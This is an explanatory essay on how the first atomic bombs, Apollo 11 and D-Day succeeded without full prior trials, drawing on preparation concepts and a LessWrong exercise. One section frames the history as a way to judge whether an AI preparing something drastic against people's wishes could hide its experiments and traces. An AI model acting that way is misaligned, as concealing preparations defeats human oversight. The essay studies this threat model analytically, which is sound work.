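# How unprecedented human projects succeeded on the first attempt, and whether an AI acting alone could prepare as they did

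## What counts as succeeding on the first attempt?

People often cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the Normandy landings as proof that something new can work the first time. The Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, set off the first nuclear explosion in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Three weeks later an American aircraft dropped a bomb of a different design, one that nobody had ever exploded, on Hiroshima, and it worked. NASA's Apollo programme landed people on the Moon in July 1969 with Apollo 11, its first attempt at a landing. On D-Day, 6 June 1944, Allied troops crossed the English Channel, landed on the defended coast of German-occupied France and stayed ashore.

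Complicated things rarely work this well on first use, and the people in charge knew it. Before D-Day the Allied commander, General Dwight Eisenhower, secretly wrote a message to release if the landings failed, announcing that he had withdrawn the troops and taking the blame himself (*Eisenhower's Two D-Day Messages*, Prologue Magazine, 2004). Five weeks before the Moon landing, the astronaut Frank Borman called William Safire, a White House speechwriter, and told him to think about what to do for the widows. Safire then drafted a speech for President Nixon to give if Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could not get off the Moon, as Jim Mann recounts in his Los Angeles Times column *The Story of a Tragedy That Was Not to Be*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, recalled in 1965 that on the morning of the desert test it was "still a very reasonable opinion" that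 something in the device was not in order (quoted in Grant, *The Trinity test*, 2020).

So three projects succeeded even though their leaders thought failure quite possible. Luck may explain part of this and preparation may explain more, but "preparation" covers several activities that need separate names.

### Words for kinds of preparation

A **one-shot project** is one in which a bad enough failure rules out a second try. A wedding dinner for sixty people is an example, because if the food burns, nobody can bring the guests back the next day to start again. The dinner is one-shot even if the cook has catered a hundred weddings, because the definition depends on the consequences of failure, not on whether the project is new.

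Engineers use a similar phrase, "one-shot device", for a product that is destroyed by use, such as an airbag or a fire extinguisher. *Robust statistical inference for accelerated life-tests with one-shot devices under log-logistic distributions* (2025) explains that a test therefore shows only whether the device had already failed by that moment, not how long it would have lasted. But an airbag maker can set off a sample to estimate how the rest will behave, which isn't possible for one-time events like the wedding and D-Day.

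Preparation for a one-shot project takes four main forms, the **four supports**. **Modelling** means predicting what will happen by calculation or simulation, as when the cook multiplies the recipe by ten and works out how long the larger joint needs in the oven. **Rehearsal** means that people or systems practise the operation before it counts, as when the waiters walk the route from kitchen to tables the evening before. A **test article** is a physical object built to be tried or destroyed in place of the real one. The cook might bake a spare cake with the same number of tiers and leave it in a warm room to see whether it sags. Two days before the desert test, Los Alamos scientists tried out a model of the bomb that contained no plutonium. **Redundancy** means having a second part, route or unit that can do the job if the first fails, such as a second oven. It protects less than it seems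 to if both ovens run off the same fuse, because one fault then disables both. Engineers call that a **common-cause failure**.

Trials also differ in how much of the system they include. A **component test** is a trial of one part or stage on its own, such as heating the oven to check that its thermostat is accurate. An **end-to-end test** is a trial of the whole system, from start to finish, under real or near-real conditions. For example, the cook could make the entire menu for sixty friends a week early, in the same hall with the same waiters.

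Engineers test components first because errors found earlier and at a lower level require changing less of the design, according to NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook*. But components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. For example, an oven and a fridge may each work, but the kitchen may be unable to run both at once.

An end-to-end test must therefore meet a high standard. The US Defense Department's testing office, DOT&E, asks in its guidance *End-to-End Testing* that a missile trial include finding the target, passing its position to the launcher, firing, hitting, and doing the intended damage, all in one event. Where cost or safety makes that impossible, DOT&E accepts a series of partial tests if they overlap, with each one starting by repeating the end of the one before. Planners must then explain why they could not run the full test and how the gap is likely to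 affect their conclusions. The Hiroshima bomb is a well-known example of such a gap. As Carr (2020) explains in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, Los Alamos tested every component but never set off a complete weapon before the attack.

### First attempt at what?

Whether the three projects "worked the first time" depends on what counts as an attempt.

Which atomic bomb was the first attempt depends on what is counted. The first nuclear explosion was the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. Counting designs gives two first attempts, because the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, while the Trinity device used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. The first use in war was at Hiroshima, and the plutonium design used on Nagasaki three days later had already been tested end to end at Trinity. A dud in the desert would have wasted scarce plutonium and time, whereas one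 over Japan would have lost the element of surprise and might have left the material in enemy hands. That is why Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, wanted the plutonium bomb to be tried somewhere else first.

Whether Apollo succeeded on its first attempt depends on what we count as an attempt and as success. Apollo 11 made the first landing, but it was the fifth Apollo flight with a crew, and the flight before it had tried everything except the landing, according to NASA's *The Apollo Program*. If we count only landing attempts, the first succeeded, as did six of the seven overall. The exception was the third, Apollo 13, which turned back after an explosion on board. If we count from the first crew NASA assigned to an Apollo spacecraft, the record begins with the deaths of three men in a launch pad fire during a test in January 1967. NASA's stated objective for Apollo 11 was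 to land and return to Earth, so the mission had not yet succeeded when Armstrong stepped onto the surface.

Normandy has the weakest claim to being a first attempt. The Australian Army Research Centre's *From the Sea* counts more than forty major assaults from the sea by the western Allies between mid-1942 and mid-1945. Several of them came before D-Day, in North Africa, Sicily and mainland Italy. An earlier raid across the Channel, at Dieppe in August 1942, had failed. But before Normandy, nobody had landed on that scale, against those defences, with the outcome of the war in the west so dependent on it.

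People who run projects tend to count precedents at whatever level makes their own project look unique. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) name this tendency in *Uniqueness Bias* and hypothesise that it makes projects go worse. A related Harvard Business Review article, *The Uniqueness Trap* (2025), draws on more than 1,300 projects, few if any of which turned out to be unique. It advises managers who can find no comparable project to break the work into components, which probably do have precedents.

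That is good advice, and it makes all three historical cases look less miraculous. But it has a limit for one-shot projects, because every part may have a precedent while the combination has none, and component tests are worst at finding faults in combinations. In the most demanding sense, then, a project is a first attempt only if nobody has run the whole thing before and failure is beyond repair. Hiroshima clearly meets the first condition, however serious one thinks a dud would have been, but Nagasaki does not. Apollo 11 meets both conditions from the last part of the descent to lift-off from the lunar surface, at least for its crew. Normandy meets the first only because of its size and location.

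### The ball and the cup

A small workshop exercise shows the difference between calculating how a system will behave and testing its parts. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) describe it in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. John Wentworth sets up a length of toy-car track as a ramp, and participants have to say where on the floor to put a cup so that a metal ball rolled down the ramp and off the edge lands in it. They get one full run, from the top of the ramp to the floor. Before that they may measure whatever they like, throw the ball through the air, or roll it down the ramp and stop it at the bottom, though Wentworth discourages tests that cover more than about half of a full run.

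The post follows two characters drawn from real sessions. Alison, who calculates, asks Wentworth to poke the ramp, sees it bend, and decides that the bending cannot matter much and would take too long to work out. She sets the energy the ball loses in height equal to the energy it gains in speed, $mgh_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and gets a speed at the end of the ramp of $v = \sqrt{2gh_1}$, or 3.4 metres per second. The fall from there to the floor takes $t = \sqrt{2h_2/g}$ seconds. Speed times time gives a distance of $2\sqrt{h_1h_2}$, or 0.8 metres. At the last moment she remembers that a rolling ball also spins, and that the spin takes some of the energy. (For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, the share is two-sevenths, which makes the ball about 15% slower and cuts the distance to just under 0.7 metres.) She corrects for the spin and finds no mistake in her arithmetic, but the ball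 misses the cup altogether.

Her algebra was fine. It described a rigid ramp, and the ramp in front of her was flexible.

Robert is a doctor who remembers little physics. He splits the problem into the ramp and the flight. For the flight, he has Wentworth drop the ball on camera and compares its position in each frame with the textbook formula. The two agree, which gives him reason to trust the formula for that stage. For the ramp, he asks for a video of the ball rolling down and stopping at the bottom, and watches it about ten times. He notices the bending, which the standard formulas don't include. Then he realises that he doesn't need to understand the bending, because the only thing he needs from the ramp is the ball's speed as it leaves. He measures that speed by counting how many pixels the ball moves between frames, and repeats the measurement to check that it is consistent. He works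 out the distance and shifts the cup half an inch further out on a hunch. The ball goes in, hitting the back of the cup and knocking it over. Wentworth and Lorell score this as a success, though one reader thought it should not count.

Robert also used a model, but only for the stage where he had already checked it against the real ball. For the stage he could not model, he ran a component test instead. Wentworth and Lorell draw a lesson from programming, which is to assume there are bugs and test the pieces to find them, especially where something looks odd.

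Most real participants do roughly what Alison did. In the comments, Wentworth estimated the overall success rate at about 5 to 15% and thought half of the winners were simply lucky. One lucky winner had dropped a factor of two from the crudest calculation, and the error happened to suit that day's ramp. About half of those who estimated the speed from video succeeded, but he was recalling only four cases, so this shows little more than that the method can work. One group that failed had used a sound method to measure the speed, but then averaged the result with the calculated speed to settle a disagreement between two members. Nathaniel Monson reported succeeding without video, though he too observed the actual ramp first. He watched one run stopped at the bottom, saw the track flex, did the standard calculation, and then moved the cup 10 to 15% closer by feel.

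Several readers felt that Robert's decisive test was too close to the real attempt. Raemon, a LessWrong user who later reviewed the post, wrote that the solution "feels kinda cheating", since he had thought the rules forbade a complete run to the end of the ramp. He had once asked Wentworth whether anyone could succeed without such a run, and Wentworth thought it seemed "way harder". Wentworth is right about the rules, which explicitly allow stopping the ball at the bottom. But the objection still holds, because rolling the ball to the edge removes the hard part of the problem and leaves a textbook one. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, compared the trick to letting an AI system become dangerously capable, then cutting the power just before it starts killing people.

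Robert could do his test safely because he could stop at the edge of the ramp, before the irreversible step. Some projects have a natural stopping point like this, as Apollo did in lunar orbit. A first-time success is much less surprising in those projects than in ones without a stopping point.

### Why the question matters for AI

Early in this discussion, Wentworth argued that people can get a technical thing right on the first try, though the skill is rare. He mentioned that the Manhattan Project's bomb had worked in its first full live test. Another commenter counted Hiroshima as a second first-try success.

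Wentworth meant the exercise as a metaphor for the position of AI developers. If a system could do irreversible harm, its developers may have only one chance to get its safety right. This is the **first critical try**, the first attempt at which failure would be unrecoverable. A LessWrong user called 1a3orn applied the metaphor to AI itself, arguing that an AI trying to produce an unprecedented technology in one attempt, such as advanced nanotechnology, would face the same problem. Ruthenis replied that a superintelligent system would be at least as able as Robert to find the one measurement that makes the messy part irrelevant. A third reader pointed out that Robert had relied on data from the real ramp, and that getting comparable data for nanotechnology would take many slow and expensive experiments.

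Experiments also leave **traces**, meaning anything that others could observe, such as purchases, computing use, staff or noise. An AI preparing something drastic against people's wishes would have to hide its experiments or do without them. The history of the three projects can partly show how much it would lose by doing without them. The relevant details are what was new on the first attempt, which stages the planners had tried beforehand, how close those trials came to a full run, what the planners had to leave to calculation, and what they held in reserve. It also matters how much of this an outsider could have seen.

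## How did the first atomic bombs work without an earlier full trial?

Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, did have an earlier full trial, at Trinity. The Trinity device and Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, had none. If Trinity had failed, the laboratory could have tried again with its next batch of plutonium. But the project had no second Little Boy and could not have finished one before the autumn.

The work behind both took a little over five years. It began with a calculation whose answer was about seventy-five times too small.

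### Measuring the way to a critical mass

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, splits a heavy nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction. Whether a bomb was practical depended on that amount, because people had to produce the material and an aircraft had to carry it.

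Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated how much uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, a bomb would need in a secret memorandum in March 1940. The British authorities had classed both men as enemy aliens and let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces the error in their estimate to one input, the likelihood that a fast neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, which they set at about eight times its real value. They seem to have taken it from a Paris measurement of the chance of any kind of collision in ordinary uranium. Unlike Alison in the ball-and-cup exercise, who did the algebra correctly but for the wrong ramp, Frisch and Peierls had a usable formula but put in a number that nobody had measured.

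Other people's measurements corrected the error. James Chadwick, then Britain's leading nuclear physicist, remembered an American result from 1939 that implied a far lower likelihood, and so a far larger critical mass, but he correctly suspected that the American figure was too low. He set up a programme at the Liverpool cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and Frisch joined him there. In the summer of 1941 the MAUD Committee, which the British government had created to assess the memorandum, gave a "most likely" critical mass fifteen times the original and a "pessimistic" one about seventy times the original, which was within a tenth of the true value. *The atomic bomb* (2026) recounts that the committee recommended an urgent effort, ideally together with the United States.

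An American committee reached the same conclusion that autumn, calling it "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". The top of its range for the critical mass was fifty times the bottom, so it knew very little about how much material would be needed, but it was still confident that some manageable amount would explode.

Los Alamos opened in March 1943 and spent the next two years narrowing the range of its estimates. Its scientists took apart four university accelerators, rebuilt them in New Mexico and learned to measure extremely small samples, because the factories would not deliver useful quantities of fissile material until late 1944. Errors in the most important inputs to their calculations fell from 25–50% or more to 5–10%. Estimates of the critical mass rose and fell as the measurements came in, and so did the scientists' mood, since every change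 altered how much material the factories had to make.

The laboratory was also lucky. Its first estimate, in 1943, was close to the one it was calculating in 1945, which Chadwick attributes to two errors that cancelled out. The physicists had overestimated how easily uranium splits and underestimated how many neutrons each split releases. By his reckoning, the true uncertainty in 1943 ran from less than half of the estimate to four and a half times it. Even the refined calculation of spring 1945 was about 40% too high by modern standards. Once enough uranium had arrived to measure the quantity directly, the first result was within about 10%, so a few months of work with the real material gave a more accurate figure than five years of improving models.

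Scientists had to rely on calculation alone to determine whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere, a possibility the physicist Edward Teller raised in 1942. No experiment could settle this safely, because the only realistic trial was a nuclear explosion itself. Hans Bethe, who would lead the laboratory's theorists, and later Emil Konopinski worked through the physics and showed that it could not happen (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Hours before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would.

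### The plutonium gun

The first plan was to build a plutonium bomb, called Thin Man, with the same mechanism as the Hiroshima bomb, a gun that joined two pieces to exceed the critical mass. By early 1944 the project was preparing dummy bomb cases for Thin Man at Wendover Army Airfield. Each had a different centre of gravity so that engineers could see which flew steadily (Morgan, 2021, *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*).

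Nobody had yet examined plutonium from a reactor. Physicists had first made the element in a cyclotron, a few millionths of a gram at a time. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first sample from X-10, a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Emilio Segrè's group found that it also contained plutonium-240, a second form of the element that often splits spontaneously. In a gun-type bomb, stray neutrons from those splits would start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still approaching each other, ruining the weapon. Segrè suspected the problem in the spring and confirmed it in July.

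The measurement is a strong example of the value of component tests. It used a small quantity of material and ended the project's main plan for plutonium a full year before anybody could have built the weapon. It worked because the sample came from the same kind of source as the bomb's plutonium would. Further tests on the cyclotron's plutonium could have kept giving reassuring results.

On 20 July 1944 Oppenheimer told his administrative board, "All possible priority should be given to the implosion program." Implosion, the method Trinity later used, squeezes plutonium to a critical state fast enough that stray neutrons don't start the chain reaction too early. He also told the board to leave nothing essential undone on the uranium gun. Within two weeks he had reorganised the laboratory.

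He could do this because an alternative already existed. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had been running small implosion experiments since the laboratory's first year, without much attention from his colleagues. In the autumn of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann looked at them and argued that implosion might need less of the scarce material than a gun would, and by early 1944 the leadership was taking the idea seriously. Lewis (2021) makes clear in *Trinity by the Numbers* that the attraction was this saving of material. The backup that rescued the plutonium programme therefore existed partly by luck, since its supporters had wanted it for a different reason.

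Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, deliberately pursued uranium and plutonium side by side because their difficulties differed. The physics of a uranium bomb was fairly well understood, and the hard part was separating enough uranium-235. Plutonium was expected to be easier to produce in quantity, but in 1943 scientists were still guessing at many of its properties. Using two materials protected the project better than two copies of one design would have, because the discovery that ended work on Thin Man, the plutonium gun design, did not affect Little Boy, the uranium bomb.

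### Simulating an implosion by hand and by punched card

An implosion is much harder to calculate than a gun. The equations for a shock wave moving through layers of material have no simple solution, so the theorists had to divide time into small steps and calculate the state of the whole device at each one. In 1943 a "computer" was a person who did such arithmetic for a living. Los Alamos started with about a dozen, many of them wives of the scientists, and ended with 25. Mary Frankel, the group's first supervisor, broke every problem into single operations and wrote them out on a form so several people could work on it at once. The group did its more important calculations twice.

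The laboratory ordered IBM punched-card machines, which businesses used for accounts, to work on the gun designs, but by the time they arrived in April 1944 they were needed more for implosion. In March, Stanley Frankel, Eldred Nelson and Richard Feynman had tested the program without the machines. They sat the human computers in a row and gave each person a single operation, such as adding or multiplying, with the results passed along on index cards. The row worked at about the speed predicted for the machines. Once the machines were running, Feynman raced them against the people, and the two were nearly tied for two days, until the people got tired. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, describes the race as a check on the machines' answers, which turned out to be right.

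Lewis says the first implosion problem took three months, but Archer says it was finished in May 1944, which would be less than two. Later problems took around three weeks, and both writers give similar reasons for the improvement. The soldiers who ran the machines didn't know what the numbers were for until Feynman got Oppenheimer's permission to tell them. They then began devising their own ways to speed up the work. The best was to print each problem's cards in a different colour, so that they could run two or three problems at once and leave fewer machines idle. Archer thinks this happened around March 1945. Before then the group was completing less than one simulation a month, and between April and July it completed twelve.

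The simulations changed what the laboratory built. Runs on the design it had favoured until late 1944 showed that an uneven squeeze might stop the device from working at all. Runs on an alternative that the theorist Robert Christy had proposed in September looked much better, so the leadership had it modelled in detail and then chose it. The Trinity test later confirmed the calculations. Lewis rightly avoids claiming too much for the simulations, because hundreds of implosion experiments were going on at the same time. But they let the laboratory drop a bad design without using plutonium to test it.

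### The spare capacity at Hanford

The bombs also needed fissile material, and the project pursued several methods of producing it at once, including an electromagnetic process for separating uranium that Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had developed. Groves put the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. In late 1942 he decided the site was too small to hold the plutonium plants as well and chose a second one at Hanford, Washington, as the Department of Energy's *Hanford Engineer Works* explains.

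The X-10 pilot reactor, which first ran in November 1943, was an intermediate step between the laboratory and Hanford. Engineers used what they learned from it to design the full-size plant. But Hanford's reactors were to run at nearly a hundred times X-10's power, a large jump to make on the evidence of a single pilot.

The first of them, the B reactor, started up on 26 September 1944 and then slowly shut itself down. It later recovered, then lost power again. The physicists worked out that fission was producing xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The chain reaction stopped as the gas built up and could resume as it decayed over the next few days. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* points out that nobody could have observed the effect at the lower power levels of earlier reactors, which included the pilot reactor whose plutonium had exposed the flaw in Thin Man.

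The B reactor recovered because DuPont, the chemical company that built it, had included about a third more fuel channels than the physics called for. Loading the extra channels with uranium gave the reactor enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, but its output became steady only when the operators had filled nearly every channel. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), the reactor did not reach full design power until February 1945, the same month Los Alamos got its first Hanford plutonium. The next two reactors started with a full load of fuel and avoided the problem.

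Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the engineers' foresight and adds that some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Physics Today's account, which is probably more instructive, is that a margin of that size was normal practice in chemical engineering at the time and that nobody had added it with xenon in mind. The margin is the only preparation in this history that dealt with a fault nobody had imagined, and it could do so because it didn't depend on knowing what the fault would be.

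The margin's importance is harder to judge. Physics Today suggests that without it the United States would probably have had to invade Japan. That seems too strong, since Little Boy used uranium from Oak Ridge and did not need Hanford. Trinity and Fat Man did need Hanford, so losing a reactor there would have delayed both.

### Why one bomb needed a test and the other did not

The uranium gun went to war untested for two reasons, and only one of them was confidence.

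Los Alamos trusted the uranium bomb without a full trial because its principle was simple and its component tests had included experiments on how close to critical the uranium pieces were. Carr writes that the odds of a malfunction were astronomically small, but Carr works at the laboratory and knew the outcome. Component tests also can't establish odds of that kind for a complete weapon that nobody has fired, and one success in one try would be unsurprising even for a bomb with a 70% chance of working. The tests do support the claim that the scientists had looked hard for ways the bomb could fail and knew of none that mattered.

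The other reason was that the project expected to have enough enriched uranium for only one bomb by the summer of 1945. A full test would have used up that bomb, and the next would have come months later. The shortage was also why the laboratory could not rely on Little Boy and abandon implosion. Norman Ramsey, a physicist on the project, wrote in a memorandum that uranium bombs would become available so rarely that their military effect would probably be small. Plutonium could supply a steady series of weapons if implosion worked.

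Hardly anyone was willing to find out in combat whether the implosion bomb worked. Bainbridge gave two reasons for testing it first. It might fail over Japan, and he thought it was an enormous step to a working device from the theory, measurements of separate quantities and experiments on parts of the problem that the laboratory had. The gun-type bomb required only a short step.

A third consideration applied whether or not the device worked. In a 1944 memorandum quoted in *Trinity Test*, Oppenheimer and George Kistiakowsky, who led the work on explosives, argued that without accurate test data the military would have to plan the bomb's use "substantially blindly". They wanted to know how big the explosion would be and what it would do at a distance.

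The decision therefore followed from both scarcity and novelty. Los Alamos might well have tested Little Boy too if uranium had been plentiful, and it would have faced a much harder choice if plutonium had been as scarce as uranium.

### Rehearsing the test

Preparations for the Trinity test began in March 1944, sixteen months before the shot, according to *Trinity*, the official report that Bainbridge compiled. As a rehearsal, the team blew up about 100 tons of TNT on a wooden tower at the test site on 7 May 1945.

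The rehearsal let the scientists calibrate their instruments, since very little was known in 1945 about the blast from more than a few tons of TNT. It was also a dress rehearsal for the organisation, according to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*. And it let the doctors study fallout, the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air. The team had dissolved a slug of irradiated material from Hanford and pumped it through a tube threaded among the boxes to track where it went.

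During the rehearsal, a stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early, before some of the instruments were ready, and the team lost data. The same fault in July would have lost measurements that the laboratory had spent a year preparing to take, and repeating that explosion would have required more plutonium. The rest of the rehearsal went well enough for the scientists to calibrate their instruments more precisely. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor in charge of radiation safety, estimated that 98% of the Hanford material had gone up into the sky, a much higher share than anyone had predicted.

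The preparations also included Jumbo, a 214-ton steel vessel meant to hold the device during the test. If the conventional explosives went off and the plutonium did not, Jumbo would contain the blast so that the laboratory could collect and reuse the plutonium. If the bomb worked, the vessel would most likely be vaporised. Morgan found that the team had considered four ways of recovering plutonium, among them a sand pile, a reinforced bunker and a great quantity of water. The water method did well at small scale, recovering 86% of a stand-in metal in one trial at a tenth of full size.

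The engineers had no data on containing an explosion of that size when they began designing the vessel. They extrapolated from wartime studies of bomb damage to buildings, then blew up small trial vessels nicknamed Jumbinos, firing at least 79 shots in one set alone. The measured pressures were 1.6 times higher than the extrapolation, which for a while made the whole idea look hopeless. The first design was to be cast in one piece, or nearly so. In May 1944 the companies that would have made it wrote to Oppenheimer with serious doubts, and he cancelled it the next month. The team had been working in parallel on a welded design, which became Jumbo.

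The laboratory never used Jumbo. By March 1945 plutonium was arriving faster and confidence had risen, so the laboratory dropped all its plans to recover plutonium from a failed test. Jumbo stood 800 yards from the tower during the test and came through intact. Bainbridge called it a "weighty albatross" and the physical sign of the laboratory's lowest hopes for implosion. It contributed nothing to Trinity's success, because it was designed only to limit the loss if the bomb failed, and growing supplies of plutonium did that better.

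On 14 July, two days before the Trinity test, the physicist Edward Creutz carried out the last trial at Los Alamos. He set off a copy of the Trinity device that was complete except for its plutonium, the first time anyone had tried an implosion at full scale. There weren't enough good explosive castings for both devices, so Kistiakowsky spent most of a night repairing flawed ones with a dental drill. He did it himself because he didn't want to ask anyone else to do an untried job.

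The first results appeared to show that the implosion would be too weak to start a runaway chain reaction. Trinity was about a day and a half away, and Oppenheimer was in a terrible state. Kistiakowsky offered to bet him a month's salary against ten dollars that the charge would work. Over the next hours, Bethe rechecked the data and concluded that Trinity would most likely succeed.

The Creutz shot shows how awkward a late test can be. It was the most realistic trial the project had run, and the first interpretation of its results was wrong. If Bethe had not reviewed it, the laboratory would have had good reason to stop. If the interpretation had been right, he might have talked himself into going ahead anyway, since everybody badly wanted the device to work and Groves had ordered the full test for the 16th, in time for Truman's talks with Stalin at Potsdam. We know from the explosion that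 Bethe was correct.

The Creutz device was a full-size copy of the bomb, but it contained no plutonium, so it could not have revealed a problem that arose at the test site on 13 July. The plutonium part had swollen slightly in the desert heat and would not go all the way in. The team worked out the cause, let the part cool for a few minutes and tried again.

The Army Air Forces formed a special B-29 bomber unit, the 509th Composite Group, to deliver the bombs. Its crews rehearsed with dummy bombs over American ranges and, in the last weeks of the war, dropped bombs on Japan that had Fat Man's shape but contained ordinary explosive. The Hiroshima mission went smoothly. On the Nagasaki mission, the crew had orders to aim by sight, but cloud covered their first target, Kokura. After several unsuccessful runs over it, they flew on to Nagasaki, their second target.

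### Trinity against the forecasts

The laboratory had scheduled the test for 4 a.m. on 16 July, when few people would be awake to see the flash. Rain arrived in the night and would have brought fallout down on the surrounding country in concentrated patches. According to Bainbridge's *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* (1976), four men had to agree before the test could go ahead. They waited for the weather to improve and approved the test at 5.10. The device exploded at about 5.30.

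Most of the forecasts had been too low. Ramsey is supposed to have bet at one point that the yield, the energy of the explosion measured in tons of TNT, would be zero. When the Jumbo team calculated in October 1944 how far fragments of the vessel might fly, they considered yields of between 50 and 500 tons. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18,000 tons, more than many people had expected. The official figure later rose to 21,000, and a recent Los Alamos reassessment puts it at 24,800, give or take 2,000. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the shock wave passed his bunker and estimated a yield of 10,000 tons from how far they moved, which was closer than most of the guesses made before the test.

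The simulations had done better than the bettors. They had predicted a good yield from the Christy design, and the laboratory had picked it for that reason. The people closest to the work still doubted it. Their doubt may have been particular to the days after the Creutz test, or it may be what reasonable people feel when they have a calculation, a set of partial experiments and no precedent.

The fallout forecast failed. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that he expected nobody outside the controlled area to be measurably exposed. The rehearsal in May had supported this view, since nearly all of the tracer had gone up and very little seemed likely to come down. But the rehearsal used only 100 tons of TNT, and the Trinity explosion was some two hundred times larger, with a cloud that rose to 45,000 feet or more. Trinity left detectable contamination over a strip about 100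 miles long and 30 miles wide. Three hours after the explosion, a monitor some 20 miles away measured 20 roentgens an hour (the roentgen was the usual unit of radiation exposure) in a canyon that the scientists renamed Hot Canyon, which was above the level of 15 at which the doctors had planned to evacuate people.

They had plans for that, including 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles, and had tried to map every household in the area. But they missed the Ratliffs, a couple and their young grandson who lived about a mile from the canyon, and found them only the next day. Hempelmann later estimated that the family received 49.4 roentgens over six weeks. This was below the limit of 75 in two weeks that the doctors had set beforehand, but an American nuclear worker today may receive only about 5 in a year. "We were just damn lucky," Hempelmann said decades later. When the National Cancer Institute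 studied the test in 2020, it found the doses too uncertain to give a firm number of cancers.

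## How did Apollo 11 land on the Moon at the first attempt?

Los Alamos could set off a complete bomb in the desert before using one in war, but NASA could not fully test a Moon landing without attempting one. Its managers therefore divided the trip into steps and flew them roughly in order. Each flight repeated most of the previous one and added something new, until only the final descent, landing, surface work and lift-off from the Moon remained.

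NASA's plan for the trip suited this approach. A three-stage Saturn V rocket sent three astronauts towards the Moon in the command module, a cone-shaped cabin attached to a service module that held the main engine and most of the oxygen and electrical supply. In lunar orbit, two of them moved into a second craft, the lunar module, and flew it down. Its lower half, the descent stage, stayed on the surface, while the upper half, the ascent stage, used its own engine to carry them back up to the command module. Robert Seamans, formerly NASA's deputy administrator, writes in the introduction to Cortright's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* (1975) that this plan cut the propulsion needed by about half. However, two astronauts would die if the two craft failed to meet in lunar orbit. NASA therefore used the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966 to practise finding another craft in Earth orbit and docking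 with it.

NASA sent robotic probes to the Moon before it sent astronauts. The first six Rangers failed, but the later ones sent back pictures until they crashed into the surface. Five of the seven Surveyors landed gently and showed that the ground would hold a lander's weight. Five Lunar Orbiters photographed possible landing sites, and their pictures became the basis for the astronauts' maps and for the model landscape in their simulators, according to NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1971), a collection of essays by the programme's managers. The Orbiters also unexpectedly revealed that the Moon's gravity is uneven, which makes an orbiting spacecraft drift from its predicted path.

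### The fire and the ground tests

Apollo's worst accident happened during a rehearsal. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were in the command module on the launch pad for a "plugs-out" test, a practice countdown with the spacecraft running on its own power. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. But the cabin was filled with pure oxygen at a little over atmospheric pressure, about three times the pressure planned for orbit, and a fire that started near the wiring spread within seconds. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died.

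Grissom had already lost patience with the project. The spacecraft's design was changing so fast that the training simulator no longer matched it, so he hung a lemon on the simulator (Compton, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, 1989).

After the fire, NASA replaced the hatch with one that a single astronaut could open in under ten seconds with one movement of his arm. It also reviewed the materials, the wiring and the test procedures. Thomas Moser, an engineer on the programme, told Smithsonian magazine that he thought the redesign had taken about eight months (*Apollo Engineers Discuss What It Took to Land on the Moon*). The first Apollo crew flew 21 months after the fire.

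Apollo's engineers ran two kinds of ground test, one of which they changed a great deal because of the fire. Qualification tests checked whether a design was sound, using test articles identical to the flight hardware. Acceptance tests checked each item going into space for manufacturing mistakes.

The list of qualification and development tests on full-scale spacecraft is long. George Low, who took over management of the spacecraft programme after the fire, counts these in his chapter of the 1971 collection:

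| Test | Amount |
|---|---|
| Flights of the escape rocket | 7 |
| Parachute drops | 40 |
| Command module impacts on land | 48 |
| Command module impacts on water | 52 |
| Lunar module drops (structure only, then complete) | 16, then 5 |
| Command and service modules in a heated and chilled vacuum | 773 hours |
| Lunar module in a heated and chilled vacuum | 2,652 hours |
| Firing of the service module's engine system | 1,474.5 minutes |
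| Firing of the lunar module's descent engine system | 220 minutes |
| Firing of the lunar module's ascent engine system | 153 minutes |

The land impact tests showed that the command module could survive landing on the ground if the wind was not too strong, and they prompted engineers to design a better shock absorber for the astronauts' couches. NASA could then launch in stronger winds.

The acceptance tests were worse. After the fire, NASA sent 79 questions to the suppliers of 33 spacecraft assemblies and found that many of the tests were inadequate and some did not exist. Suppliers often shook a component only as hard as the flight would, which was too gentle to expose a bad solder joint. Some did not check whether the component worked while it was being shaken. NASA changed the vibration test for 80 of about 150 lunar module items and for 80 of just over 200 items in the other two modules.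 It also added or revised tests at high and low temperatures for another 125 items.

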